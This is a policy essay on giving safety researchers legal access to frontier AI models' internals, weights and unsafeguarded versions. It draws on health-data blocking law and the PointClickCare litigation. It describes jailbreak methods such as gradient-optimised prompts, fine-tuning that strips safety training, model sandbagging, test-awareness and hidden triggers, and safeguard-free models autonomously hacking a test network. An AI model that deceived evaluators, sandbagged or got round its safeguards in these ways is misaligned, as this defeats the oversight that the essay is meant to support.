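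If the other 37 groups then asked for the same access, each request would look just as affordable on its own. All 38 requests together would cost $15.2 million a year, or about 3 percent of revenue. They might also require 19 engineers who know the model's internal systems, if each engineer could support two groups, and the developer might have more trouble finding those engineers than finding the money.

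Health data rarely raises this problem. Most of the cost of an interface is in building it, and connecting another company costs comparatively little, so it makes sense to treat giving one company access as strong evidence that giving it to another is feasible. A developer that opens a model's internals to researchers also builds the tools once, but it has to pay for computing and support again for every group.

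An access law should let a developer refuse requests when it has no places left for researchers. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to state its capacity before it received any requests, and the regulator would need to be able to check the figure. The body that approves researchers would then decide which groups got the places, because a developer could fill them with friendly teams and truthfully tell everyone else that it was full.

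None of this helps the university group if it does not know that the other two have access. The health rules require an actor to give reasons, but not to disclose what it provides to others. Under an access law, a developer that refuses on this ground should have to state how many groups have similar access and in what form, though it could leave out their names. If the developer lied, the regulator could prove that much more easily than it could win a dispute over the meaning of "substantial".

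### Discouraging the first grant

A serious drawback of the stricter wording is that a developer that gave nobody access to activations could still use the exhausted condition, while one that had given access to even one group could not. In the example, the developer might have been willing to spend $800,000 a year on two groups. But if admitting them could commit it to admitting all 40, at a cost of $16 million, it might have refused those two as well.

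ONC argued that its changes would still protect vendors from having to build one-off interfaces, because a vendor that had not given similar access to anyone else could still use the condition. This would protect a vendor that does not want to build any interface, but not one that is willing to build an interface for a single partner without serving everyone.

The deterrent is probably weaker for record vendors than it would be for AI developers. A vendor's first customer pays for the interface, and later customers pay a share of the costs plus a profit, whereas research access earns a developer little or nothing. Access has other benefits, such as learning about a flaw before criminals find it, and developers have run access programmes voluntarily. But a small voluntary trial is easy to cancel, and a company's lawyers may well advise against one that could create obligations to dozens of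 other groups. Because ONC's proposal never took effect, there is no evidence from health data of how often this would happen.

Some developers will have to make a first grant of access anyway. Those that signed the EU's Code promised to give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include access to a model's internal computations. If evaluators counted as "any other entity" under a US access law, these developers could no longer use the exhausted condition, even if they had never given an independent researcher access. They might respond by interpreting "adequate" more narrowly in Europe. Leaving evaluators out of the comparison would remove that incentive, but a developer could then hire every team it liked as an evaluator and tell the rest that nobody else had access. The risk of developers using this loophole seems greater, because the European Commission can insist on adequate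 access, whereas a rejected researcher can do little about a comparison that leaves out the developer's contractors.

One solution is to exempt trials. A developer could admit up to three groups to a new form of access for six months without giving other groups a right to it. The law would have to allow only one trial for each form of access, or developers would start a new trial every six months.

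ONC's alternative of deleting the exhausted condition might also deter developers less than the new wording would. A developer would then have to argue that a request was infeasible under the circumstances. Access it had already given to partners would weaken its argument, but only as one consideration among several, so a first grant would not settle every later request. But neither side could predict the outcome, and the developer could afford a long dispute more easily than a university group could.

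The most reliable solution is to stop developers from refusing everyone. The law could require each large developer to provide a minimum number of places for research on a model's internals, perhaps five, with more for companies with higher revenue. A developer would then gain nothing by turning away the first group. It might still treat the minimum as a maximum, so the stricter wording should apply to further requests, and the developer would have to prove that it lacked capacity for a sixth group.

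## The security exception and how to detect a pretext

A developer with ample money and staff cannot easily claim that a request for access is infeasible, but it can still refuse on the grounds that access would be dangerous. The security exception in the health data rules lets health record vendors make the same argument. In 2025 a federal appeals court examined one vendor's security claim in detail and concluded that it was probably a pretext for hurting a competitor.

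### The conditions for a security claim

The exception, as published in the eCFR, requires a security measure to be directly related to safeguarding the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information, so protecting a vendor's revenue does not count. Those three terms roughly mean keeping records private, accurate and available to the people who need them.

The measure must also be "tailored to the specific security risk being addressed". If criminals steal one clinic's passwords, the vendor can lock that clinic's accounts, but it would struggle to justify locking everyone's. The vendor must apply the measure consistently and without discrimination, so a download limit on a rival's software must also apply to a partner's.

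Finally, the vendor needs either a written security policy or a finding based on the facts of the case. The policy must respond to risks the vendor has assessed, follow a recognised standard or best-practice guidance, and set objective timeframes and other parameters for handling incidents. A vendor without such a policy must find that the measure is necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access.

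Only a vendor without a security policy has to look for a milder alternative, though the tailoring condition partly requires the same thing. Exempting vendors that have a policy makes sense for security staff, who block suspicious logins all day and cannot write a justification for each. Developers would refuse research projects less often and have more time to decide, so an access law could require them to look for alternatives every time.

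The exception for preventing harm is much stricter about who decides. Unless the data is faulty or may belong to the wrong patient, a licensed professional who has treated the patient must judge the risk, so a vendor cannot decide on its own that an accurate record is too dangerous to release. The patient may have a right to a review of that judgement. The actor withholding the record must also reasonably believe that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm to a person, and it may withhold no more than necessary.

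The performance exception lets a vendor take its system down for maintenance, or act against an outside program that slows the system, but only for as long as necessary. The security exception has no explicit time limit. A vendor that wants to keep a program out permanently therefore has a reason to describe a slowdown as a security risk.

### Real Time's bots and PointClickCare's puzzles

Real Time Medical Systems analyses nursing home records for small changes, such as weight loss, that may be early signs of a crisis like sepsis. It serves about 1,700 nursing homes, and roughly 1,400 of them keep their records with PointClickCare, which supplies software to more than half of US nursing homes. Judge James Wynn described the companies' dispute in the opinion for the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (Wynn 2025, *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc*).

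Real Time and PointClickCare have no contract with each other. The nursing homes give Real Time login details, and since March 2014 Real Time has used those logins to run bots, automated users that download the records. Without bots, it would need 450 people working around the clock. PointClickCare's standard contract barred nursing homes from letting anyone extract data with bots, subject to the Cures Act, but PointClickCare did not object to Real Time's bots for about eight years.

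Around 2020 or 2021, PointClickCare began considering whether to sell analytics itself and soon started buying Real Time's competitors. In 2022 both companies bid to help Maryland's health information exchange watch for disease outbreaks in nursing homes, and Real Time won. That November PointClickCare introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles that software usually cannot solve. Real Time set up a team to solve them by hand and cut its downloads from four a day to two.

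In May 2023 the companies began to discuss a merger. Real Time disclosed its methods, customers and finances under a nondisclosure agreement. PointClickCare knew that Real Time's business depended on bots, but did not raise them as a security concern during the talks.

In early October PointClickCare started showing CAPTCHA images that people could not read either, and locking accounts after failed attempts to solve them. Real Time learned only then that PointClickCare did not want to buy the company. By early November Real Time had lost access to the records of more than 700 nursing homes.

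Engineers at both companies then began work on a connection that needed no bots. Real Time would get about 30 percent of the data through PointClickCare's standard interface, and PointClickCare would export the rest. The engineers had built about a third of the connection to the interface when PointClickCare stopped replying. On 14 December it refused to supply the export. It also refused to change its standard contract, which barred Real Time from developing products that PointClickCare, in its "sole discretion", considered directly competitive. It had changed that contract for other companies, including three competitors.

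Real Time sued in January 2024. The unreadable images became rare for a few months, then returned in May and cut off more than 600 nursing homes. In July Judge Paula Xinis ordered PointClickCare to stop using them, and on 12 March 2025 the appeals court upheld the order.

### Why the exceptions failed

PointClickCare conceded that using unsolvable puzzles and locking accounts was information blocking unless an exception applied. It relied on the manner, performance and security exceptions. The court put the burden of proving them on PointClickCare, not Real Time.

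PointClickCare argued that the manner exception let it offer its standard interface instead because the two sides had not agreed on terms. Wynn answered that a company "cannot reach agreeable terms" only if it has made reasonable efforts and can explain why they failed. PointClickCare had stopped responding, and its interface left out about 70 percent of what Real Time had requested.

The evidence for the performance exception was mainly two graphs from April 2023, six months before the unreadable images appeared. They showed heavy use by accounts that a customer had attributed to Real Time. PointClickCare had no evidence that its system ran better after Real Time halved its downloads, or after the lockouts. One of its executives declared that a Real Time bot had once brought down a database, affecting 10,000 patients for about an hour. The court disregarded this because he gave no date or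 documents and did not mention it when he testified.

PointClickCare argued that the security danger of bots was "an obvious point that should not require documentation". The court disagreed, because any access to an electronic system carries some risk. Nobody had evidence of a breach at Real Time, which held the highest security certification in its field. PointClickCare could have used milder measures, such as getting a list of Real Time's usernames and calling to check when one of those accounts downloaded an unusual amount.

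The security and performance exceptions also failed because PointClickCare had acted inconsistently. Its witness said it would suspect a bot at 5,000 to 10,000 requests a day, yet one account made well over 5,000 a day for more than six months before PointClickCare put it on a watch list. PointClickCare also started, stopped and restarted the lockouts as the companies' dealings changed. The judges thought the record strongly supported an inference that security and performance "were a cover for its true motivations (hurting a competitor)".

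### The best case for PointClickCare

PointClickCare had a better argument than its evidence suggests. A criminal with a stolen nursing home password would use a bot, because opening a million records by hand would take too long. A PointClickCare spokesman made much the same point to McKnight's Long-Term Care News. A vendor that bans all bots can treat any account that behaves like one as an intruder and cut it off at once. Each bot it permits makes intruders harder to spot, even if the company running the bot is honest.

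McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that Judge Xinis asked PointClickCare how Real Time could be a risk after ten years without evidence of harm. But ten years is too short a period to judge the risk of a rare disaster, and a company that holds the records of 1.6 million patients should not have to wait for one to happen. In a June 2024 filing quoted by McKnight's, PointClickCare also warned that unlimited queries could cause outages and harm patients. It said about 1,900 other companies had integrated with its system securely.

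The contracts helped PointClickCare too. At the hearing in January 2025, Judge Toby Heytens pointed out that Real Time could access the records only through nursing homes, which had agreed not to allow bots (Courthouse News' *Medical tech companies take their bot battle to Fourth Circuit* (2025)).

A vendor that had enforced its ban from the start, treated every bot alike and offered a workable export might well have won. PointClickCare's refusal to provide the export is the hardest fact to explain, because the export would have removed the bots. The company also testified that it would prefer hundreds of human users to the bots. Human users would put less strain on the servers, but each would need a login that someone could steal.

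### A federal ban in a state lawsuit

The Cures Act does not let private parties sue over information blocking. Real Time sued instead for unfair competition under Maryland law, which covers harming a business by "fraud, deceit, trickery or unfair methods of any sort". Real Time used the federal violation as evidence that PointClickCare's methods were unfair.

The Electronic Health Record Association and American Hospital Association (2024) objected in a brief that Congress had left enforcement to HHS alone and that such lawsuits would let competitors bypass HHS. Wynn accepted that the associations had genuine concerns about how predictable the law would be, but saw no sign that Congress had meant to displace state law.

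The full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 23 April 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn PI* (2025). In June PointClickCare asked the district court to dismiss the case, calling the evidence so far "limited and one-sided". It argued that Real Time had forfeited the court's help by knowingly running bots that its customers' contracts prohibited (Fierce Healthcare's *PointClickCare files to dismiss RTMS' information blocking lawsuit*). It also said that Real Time had refused to pay a reasonable rate for another form of access.

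The Sequoia Project's *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc., v. PointClickCare Technologies Inc., d/b/a PointClickCare* lists no ruling after the injunction. The courts had decided only that Real Time was likely to win, so the finding of pretext is provisional. healthapiguy's *The Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare Casebook* suggests that to do better at trial, PointClickCare would need details of the security threat, logs of the bots' effect on its system, or proof that Real Time had walked away from the talks.

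Safety researchers could not easily bring a similar lawsuit. Real Time was a competitor that stood to lose customers. A university team denied access to a model mostly loses the chance to publish a paper, which unfair competition law was not designed to protect. If legislators want courts to examine developers' refusals, they will probably have to give researchers their own right to sue.

### Signs of pretext

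The conditions of the exception and the facts of the case suggest several signs that a security claim is a pretext:

- The company restricts a rival or critic but lets others do the same thing, or does it itself.
- It tolerated the conduct for years and objected only when it had something to gain.
- It names the risk only after it has refused.
- It has no incident log, risk assessment or threshold from before the refusal.
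- The restriction does little to reduce the stated risk, or blocks harmless users as well.
- It offers no alternative, or turns down one that would remove the risk.
- It attaches conditions unrelated to security, such as a promise not to compete.

Turning down a safer alternative is the strongest of these signs, because a company that is really worried about bots should welcome a way to do without them. Long tolerance is weaker evidence, because criminals' methods change and the company may have been careless before. Missing records are also weaker evidence against a small clinic than against a large AI developer, which has the resources to keep them.

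An investigator can usually check whether a health record vendor discriminates by comparing its partners' access with a rival's. An AI developer, however, could refuse all outsiders access to a model's internals, leaving no difference among outsiders to find. The investigator would then have to compare the researcher with the developer's own contractors, and ask what security the contractors have that the researcher lacks.

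PointClickCare's conduct changed as it entered Real Time's market. An AI developer may have more to fear from embarrassment than from competition, so an investigator should check what the researcher had recently published or was about to publish when the developer's conduct changed.

### Three refusals by an AI developer

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a model conceals information during safety tests. The team asks for a copy of the weights, then for a version without safeguards, and then for supervised access to the model's internals. The developer refuses each request on security grounds.

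The developer can easily defend its refusal to share the weights. If someone stole the team's copy, the developer could not recall it or switch it off. If no outsider with similar security has a copy, the developer is not discriminating against the team. The refusal would look like a pretext if the developer had already published the same weights, or had given them to a business partner with weaker security than the university's.

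The risk of theft justifies refusing only to give the research team a copy of the model's weights. The developer could still run the team's experiments on its own servers. If it refuses to do that too, it needs a reason other than theft.

The version without safeguards raises a different problem, because its answers might help someone build a weapon or attack a network. If the team used it through the developer's servers, the weights would stay where they were and nobody would have broken into anything. The claim therefore belongs under an exception for preventing harm rather than one for security.

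Unlike a doctor who knows the patient, an AI developer would be judging a danger to strangers from a model it sells, and it may have its own reasons to keep the results private. An independent reviewer should be able to overrule the developer, much as some patients can ask for a review of a doctor's decision.

Whether this refusal is honest depends on what the team needs. For research on concealment, the developer might be able to remove the filters on questions about the model itself and keep those on weapons. If it refuses to remove any filter, the restriction is broader than the risk. If the team wants to test whether the model conceals knowledge of biological weapons, it needs the weapons filters removed, and the developer has a much stronger case for refusing.

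Refusing supervised access to a model's internals looks the most suspicious. The research team would send in its tests and receive some of the numbers the model computes, while the developer would keep the weights, record every query and be able to stop the session. Like the export that PointClickCare turned down, this arrangement already removes the most obvious danger.

The developer may still have a real concern. Suppose it says that someone who collected ten million sets of these numbers could reconstruct part of the model. If the team needs only 200,000 sets, a cap at that level seems to solve the problem. If the developer first mentions reconstruction after the team complains, has no earlier assessment of the risk and will not discuss a cap, the claim is probably a pretext. But if it produces an assessment from last year concluding that even 200,000 sets would be too many, the late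 timing and the refusal to discuss a cap are no longer enough to show a pretext.

### Claims that a judge cannot assess alone

Judge Xinis did not need expertise in databases to rule against PointClickCare, because she could see that the images were unreadable, follow the timeline and notice that documents were missing. The appeals judges searched the watch list themselves and concluded that at least 131 of its users belonged to Real Time, whereas PointClickCare had identified 119.

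A more careful company would leave less evidence of a pretext. McDermott Will & Schulte advise companies that hold health data to log their negotiations, record the resources that each request would take, follow the same procedures for competitors as for others, and document any performance problems. This is good advice, but a dishonest company could follow it too, so somebody still has to judge whether the risk is real even when the records are in order.

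In the example, a judge would need to know whether 200,000 sets of numbers are enough to reconstruct part of the model, and whether rounding the numbers would prevent this without ruining the study. For the version without safeguards, the judge would have to decide how much the model's answers would add to what a criminal could find elsewhere. Lawyers can question witnesses about these questions, but if the developer's engineers are the only witnesses who know the model, the judge has little to compare their testimony with.

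The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help, since it already tests models for the government and can handle secret findings. But it does this testing under agreements with the developers, so it may be reluctant to antagonise them. University security researchers are more independent, though some will want the same access for themselves. Commercial security firms have the skills too, but may hope to win the developer's business.

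The body that approves researchers could keep a list of experts who have declared their interests, and the regulator or judge could choose one for each dispute. The developer should contribute to the cost but have no say in the choice.

Where possible, the expert should test the claim rather than only give an opinion. In the reconstruction dispute, the developer could give the expert the access the team wants, on the developer's premises, and allow two weeks to try to rebuild part of the model. If the expert succeeds, the developer has proved its point. A failure proves less, because a thief might have more time or skill, but it would show that the developer was at least too confident in its assessment. A developer that refuses the test should have to explain why.

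Claims about weapons are harder to test openly. The few people qualified to judge them often work for governments, and the evidence may be too dangerous to show to the team. The team then couldn't answer the main argument against it. A lawyer or scientist with security clearance could examine the evidence on the team's behalf and challenge it in private.

The process also has to be quick. Real Time waited more than nine months from the first unreadable images to the injunction, although it could point to hundreds of nursing homes at risk. An access law could give the expert 30 days and require the developer to maintain the team's existing access in the meantime.

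Sometimes the expert cannot tell who is right, and the burden of proof will decide the case. The Fourth Circuit put that burden on the company withholding the data, and the same rule would suit supervised access, which a developer can cut off if something goes wrong. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights, so a team that asks for its own copy should have to prove it can keep the copy safe.

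## What deeper access reveals and what it risks

Whether it is plausible to refuse a request on security grounds depends partly on what the researcher asked for. A copy of a model's weights and a list of word probabilities both give more access than ordinary queries, but they carry very different risks.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box are too coarse to show such differences. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe access in more detail. They focus on outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, usually at the developer's invitation, but independent researchers use the same techniques.

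### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues consider what evaluators can do with the model, what unpublished information they receive, and how long they have. They combine these into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Black-box access, minimal information | Grey-box access, substantial information | White-box access, comprehensive information |
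| Model access | Queries; versions from different points in training; "helpful-only" versions, without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; turning input and output filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data; changing how the model picks its next word; log-probabilities (how likely each word was); the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients (how small changes inside the model affect its output) and logits (raw scores for possible next words); fine-tuning with a custom measure of error; full access to the filters |
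| Information | Topics in and out of the training data; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training; the model's specification, standing instructions, tools and permissions; assertions about internal tests; a list of safeguards, with their design and performance | Connections to tools and data; settings used when the model runs; a detailed description of internal test methods | Detailed contents of the training data and how staff selected it; design of the software that lets the model act as an agent; full internal test reports and transcripts; results on how well safeguards work; filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
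| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools can support white-box access |

Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They think signatories must provide at least AL1, though they accept that the Code can be read differently. In 2025, the evaluators who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had only about a week.

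They also think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Ordinary queries

Anyone with an account can query a model to look for jailbreaks, false answers and harmful advice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Queries also work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

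The paper adds that the results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice, which is true only if the model behaves the same way when it detects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo Research, one of its evaluators, raised the concern that the model might have known it was being tested.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on queries alone. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models were mostly black-box, as far as the public knew. Testers can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, and their results depend on what they think to ask. They cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

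Querying a model can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. A model that refuses 10,000 requests for help with a weapon might still comply with one that is worded differently. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often do not match how the model reached its answer.

Seeing the model's written reasoning helps more. The evaluator METR has used it to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limits of what a model can do. When a model answers only "I can't solve this," its reasoning might show that it had the solution and withheld it. But the reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, so finding no sign of a problem in it is weaker evidence than finding one.

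The main commercial danger of queries is distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models this way. Developers can watch for suspicious patterns and cap the number of queries. Any customer could attempt distillation, so the danger is a poor reason to refuse researchers the access customers already have.

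### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, then picks one, usually with some randomness. Ordinary users see the chosen tokens but not the probabilities.

If a model gives a particular harmful reply once in every 100,000 attempts, a researcher who asks 10,000 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to ask about 300,000 times for a 95 percent chance. A researcher with access to token probabilities can instead submit the reply and calculate how likely the model is to write it by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the remaining tokens together have a probability of 1 in 100 given the first, the reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

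This measures the probability of one exact wording, so the true chance of a harmful reply is higher. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on the reasoning, and the researcher has to average over many samples. Even so, probabilities can replace many queries. That matters most to university groups, which may not be able to afford a million answers.

Probabilities also reveal part of the model's design. The last step in a typical model turns an internal list of several thousand numbers into scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because this calculation is the same every time, the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list and use it to estimate the model's size. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered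 such details from commercial models.

A model's size is a trade secret, but disclosing it would not endanger the public. A developer could keep the size secret and still support the study described above by capping the number of requests and returning probabilities only for the reply that the researcher submits, not for every possible token.

### Versions without safeguards

A model has two layers of safeguards, filters that block some requests and answers, and training that makes the model refuse other requests. Removing only the filters may achieve very little, because the trained refusals remain.

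OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives cyber defenders less restricted models, which can respond to far more cybersecurity requests than the ordinary version. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. The same model without its system-level cyber guardrails responded to 2 percent, and a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95 percent.

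A law that entitled researchers to "a version without filters" could leave them facing nearly as many refusals as before, because removing filters does not remove the refusals trained into the model. The law would also have to mention helpful-only versions, as AL1 does. Developers cannot simply switch off trained refusals on one topic, so a researcher who needs lighter safeguards only for cybersecurity may depend on the developer having already trained such a version.

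With both layers gone, a researcher can measure what the model is able to do, even on tasks it would otherwise refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this in its latest hacking tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

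GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. But the network had no security staff watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a well-defended company should be harder to break into. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

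A researcher with an ordinary account would have struggled to discover this. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *path to astra*). By this measure, the newer model looks safer. AISI's tests show it is also much more capable, which matters if anyone gets past the safeguards.

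The same results show why developers guard these versions closely. A criminal would need only a researcher's password to misuse them, without stealing the weights. A cap on queries would not help much, since a $50 attack uses less computing power than many ordinary studies.

Restricting what the model can reach would be more effective. For hacking research, the developer could run the model in a closed network, as AISI did, with no internet connection. Most other research can be done without giving the model hacking tools. The developer could also require hardware security keys and have someone monitor the sessions.

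The Access Levels are a poor guide to how strict such controls should be. They measure how much a researcher can see, so a model version without safeguards is still in AL1, where researchers see only inputs and outputs. If misused, that version could do far more damage than the probabilities available in AL2. A law that set security requirements by level alone would therefore protect that version too weakly.

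The findings can be dangerous as well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for cyber risks, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category. The tests include looking for unreported flaws. When a model finds one, the evaluator's files contain a working method of attack until the software's maker fixes the flaw. Evaluators should store these files securely, report flaws to the maker promptly and delete transcripts they no longer need.

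### Fine-tuning

A model's poor answer can look the same whether the model lacks the knowledge, withholds it because of its training, or is deliberately underperforming (which researchers call sandbagging).

Fine-tuning can help distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it. Suppose a model gives vague answers about making a toxin. A research team trains a copy on a few hundred good answers to related questions, then asks it questions that those answers did not cover. If the copy now answers well, the original probably had the knowledge already. To check that the training examples did not teach it, the team could train a weaker model on the same examples and see whether it improves as much.

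In 2024 there was already good reason to think that researchers could find hidden dangers by modifying a model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which researchers who could tamper with a model found dangerous capabilities that querying had not revealed.

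This is the best evidence that deeper access changes findings, but it comes mostly from open models. Developers have let outsiders fine-tune some closed models, but by January 2026 outside evaluators had not used white-box methods on them. Closed models may have better safeguards against such methods, or more may be hidden in them.

Developers usually filter the training data when they sell fine-tuning to customers. AL2 calls for "unfiltered" fine-tuning because a filter would remove the examples that a safety team needs. This fine-tuning produces a copy of the model with weaker safeguards, and the training examples could help a criminal weaken other models. The developer can reduce the risk from the copy by keeping it on its own servers and deleting it after the study, but the team has to keep the examples secure.

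AL3 would also let researchers replace the loss function, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Besides giving the model examples to imitate, a team could, for instance, reward it for revealing something while penalising any other change in its behaviour.

### Activations and gradients

Researchers with access to activations can investigate what information a model has available while it answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model gives different answers to liberals and conservatives. An auditor who can only query the model can only compare examples, which may not be typical.

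With access to the model's activations, the auditor can record what happens inside it during chats with each group and train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the groups apart. If good probes fail, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adjust to them. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Under AL3 the auditor could then change the relevant activations and see whether the answers change.

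Researchers have used similar methods to look for internal signs of lying and sandbagging. These methods could help the university team from the earlier example find out whether a model conceals information during safety tests. But a badly built probe may fail, and one that works on staged lies may miss real ones.

Gradients help researchers attack a model by showing which small change to an input would most weaken a refusal. A program can then improve a prompt step by step instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Keeping a model's gradients secret protects it only partly, because in some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers developed prompts on an open model and then used them on the closed ones.

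The risk that someone could reconstruct part of a model from its internal data depends on which data are shared. Casper and colleagues write that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, while sharing the products of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They conclude that developers need a way to object to specific requests and have someone rule on their objections.

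Researchers often do not need the raw activations. The team looking for concealment could send its probe to the developer's servers and get back only the probe's accuracy and a few examples. It would then lose the chance to notice something unexpected in the data, which is how many discoveries happen, so it might reasonably ask for a limited sample of the activations too.

### Studying the weights without taking a copy

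Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access. Researchers can run any process on the model, including fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks, but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this restriction is the only difference from full white-box access.

In principle, a law could require developers to permit every technique in AL3 without letting the weights leave their servers. The law should say explicitly that the weights can stay there, because people already use the term AL3 in different ways. Charnock and colleagues' table for AL3 lists neither a copy of the weights nor the ability to read them. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include full access to the weights in AL3.

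A copy would still let researchers work without the developer watching, changing the model halfway through or retiring it, and another team could repeat the work years later. But a leak would be permanent. AISI warns that people can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights have been released and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The same is true of stolen weights. AISI also points out that while the most capable models remain closed, defenders have time to prepare for similar capabilities becoming available without safeguards. A theft would shorten that time.

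Giving researchers a copy of a model can lead to a leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Developers have several ways to provide access without a copy, and each has costs:

- A research API lets teams work remotely. It is the most convenient option for them, but the developer has to build it. In 2024 nobody knew how to make one that was flexible enough for serious audits and also fully secure.
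- With a mock model, researchers get complete access to a stand-in, write their tests on it and send the finished tests to the developer to run on the real model. The researchers can work freely at first, but if a test fails on the real model they may struggle to find out why.
- A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without showing the researcher the model or showing the developer the test. It would solve the problem of developers watching the research. But enclaves are still slow for very large computations, and all parties have to be online at the same time.
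- On supervised premises, researchers work directly with the model at the developer's offices. This gives them more freedom than an API with less risk of a leak, but they have to travel, and the developer has to provide space, equipment and escorts.

On-site inspections are routine in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. But a treaty organisation backs those inspectors, while a university team might have to pay for its own accommodation.

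Developers may object that visiting researchers could carry secrets to a competitor. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees are a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But developers have more influence over employees, who can lose their jobs. An access law could narrow that gap by making it an offence for researchers to misuse confidential material.

### Documents and logs

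Even complete access to a model leaves some questions unanswered. A researcher who finds that a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious cannot tell from the weights whether the developer tried to remove that information from the training data or had already found the problem in its own tests.

Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Developers of closed models rarely allow such a search. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled querying, which would let a researcher find out, for example, how many documents mention a given pathogen without downloading any of them.

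Internal test reports let outsiders check a developer's claims. A developer can make a model look safer by publishing only results with safeguards on, and full reports would expose this. They would also show whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects the model's limits or a lack of effort by the testers.

Such reports can contain hazardous details, such as the names of pathogens or prompts that defeat the safeguards. Developers can redact details that do not affect the conclusions, or let researchers read the reports under supervision. A simpler option is for the developer to give a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not verify this, so such statements are useful mainly if the developer faces a penalty for false ones.

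Logs of the model's conversations with customers would show how people actually misuse it, which laboratory tests cannot. The logs also contain personal information, so they raise much the same privacy problem as health records. Researchers could often manage with totals or with conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

Documents cannot replace access to the model. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has read all the training data. Documents also help little if the researcher has only a week to read them.

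### How security experts ranked the risks

In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, Hurel and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to match types of access with their dangers. The paper draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on contributions from 39 experts in all, including AI engineers, evaluators, red teamers, security specialists and policy experts. Harrington and Vermeulen were among the participants.

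The paper covers seven categories of risk. Besides stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, they are:

- theft of the model, either by copying the weights or by distillation
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model
- manipulation of the model, for example by inserting a hidden trigger
- jailbreaking and other ways around the safeguards
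- accidental exposure of sensitive information.

The paper treats weaponisation, or using the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. A rating of "high" means that an attack would be significantly harder without the access in question:

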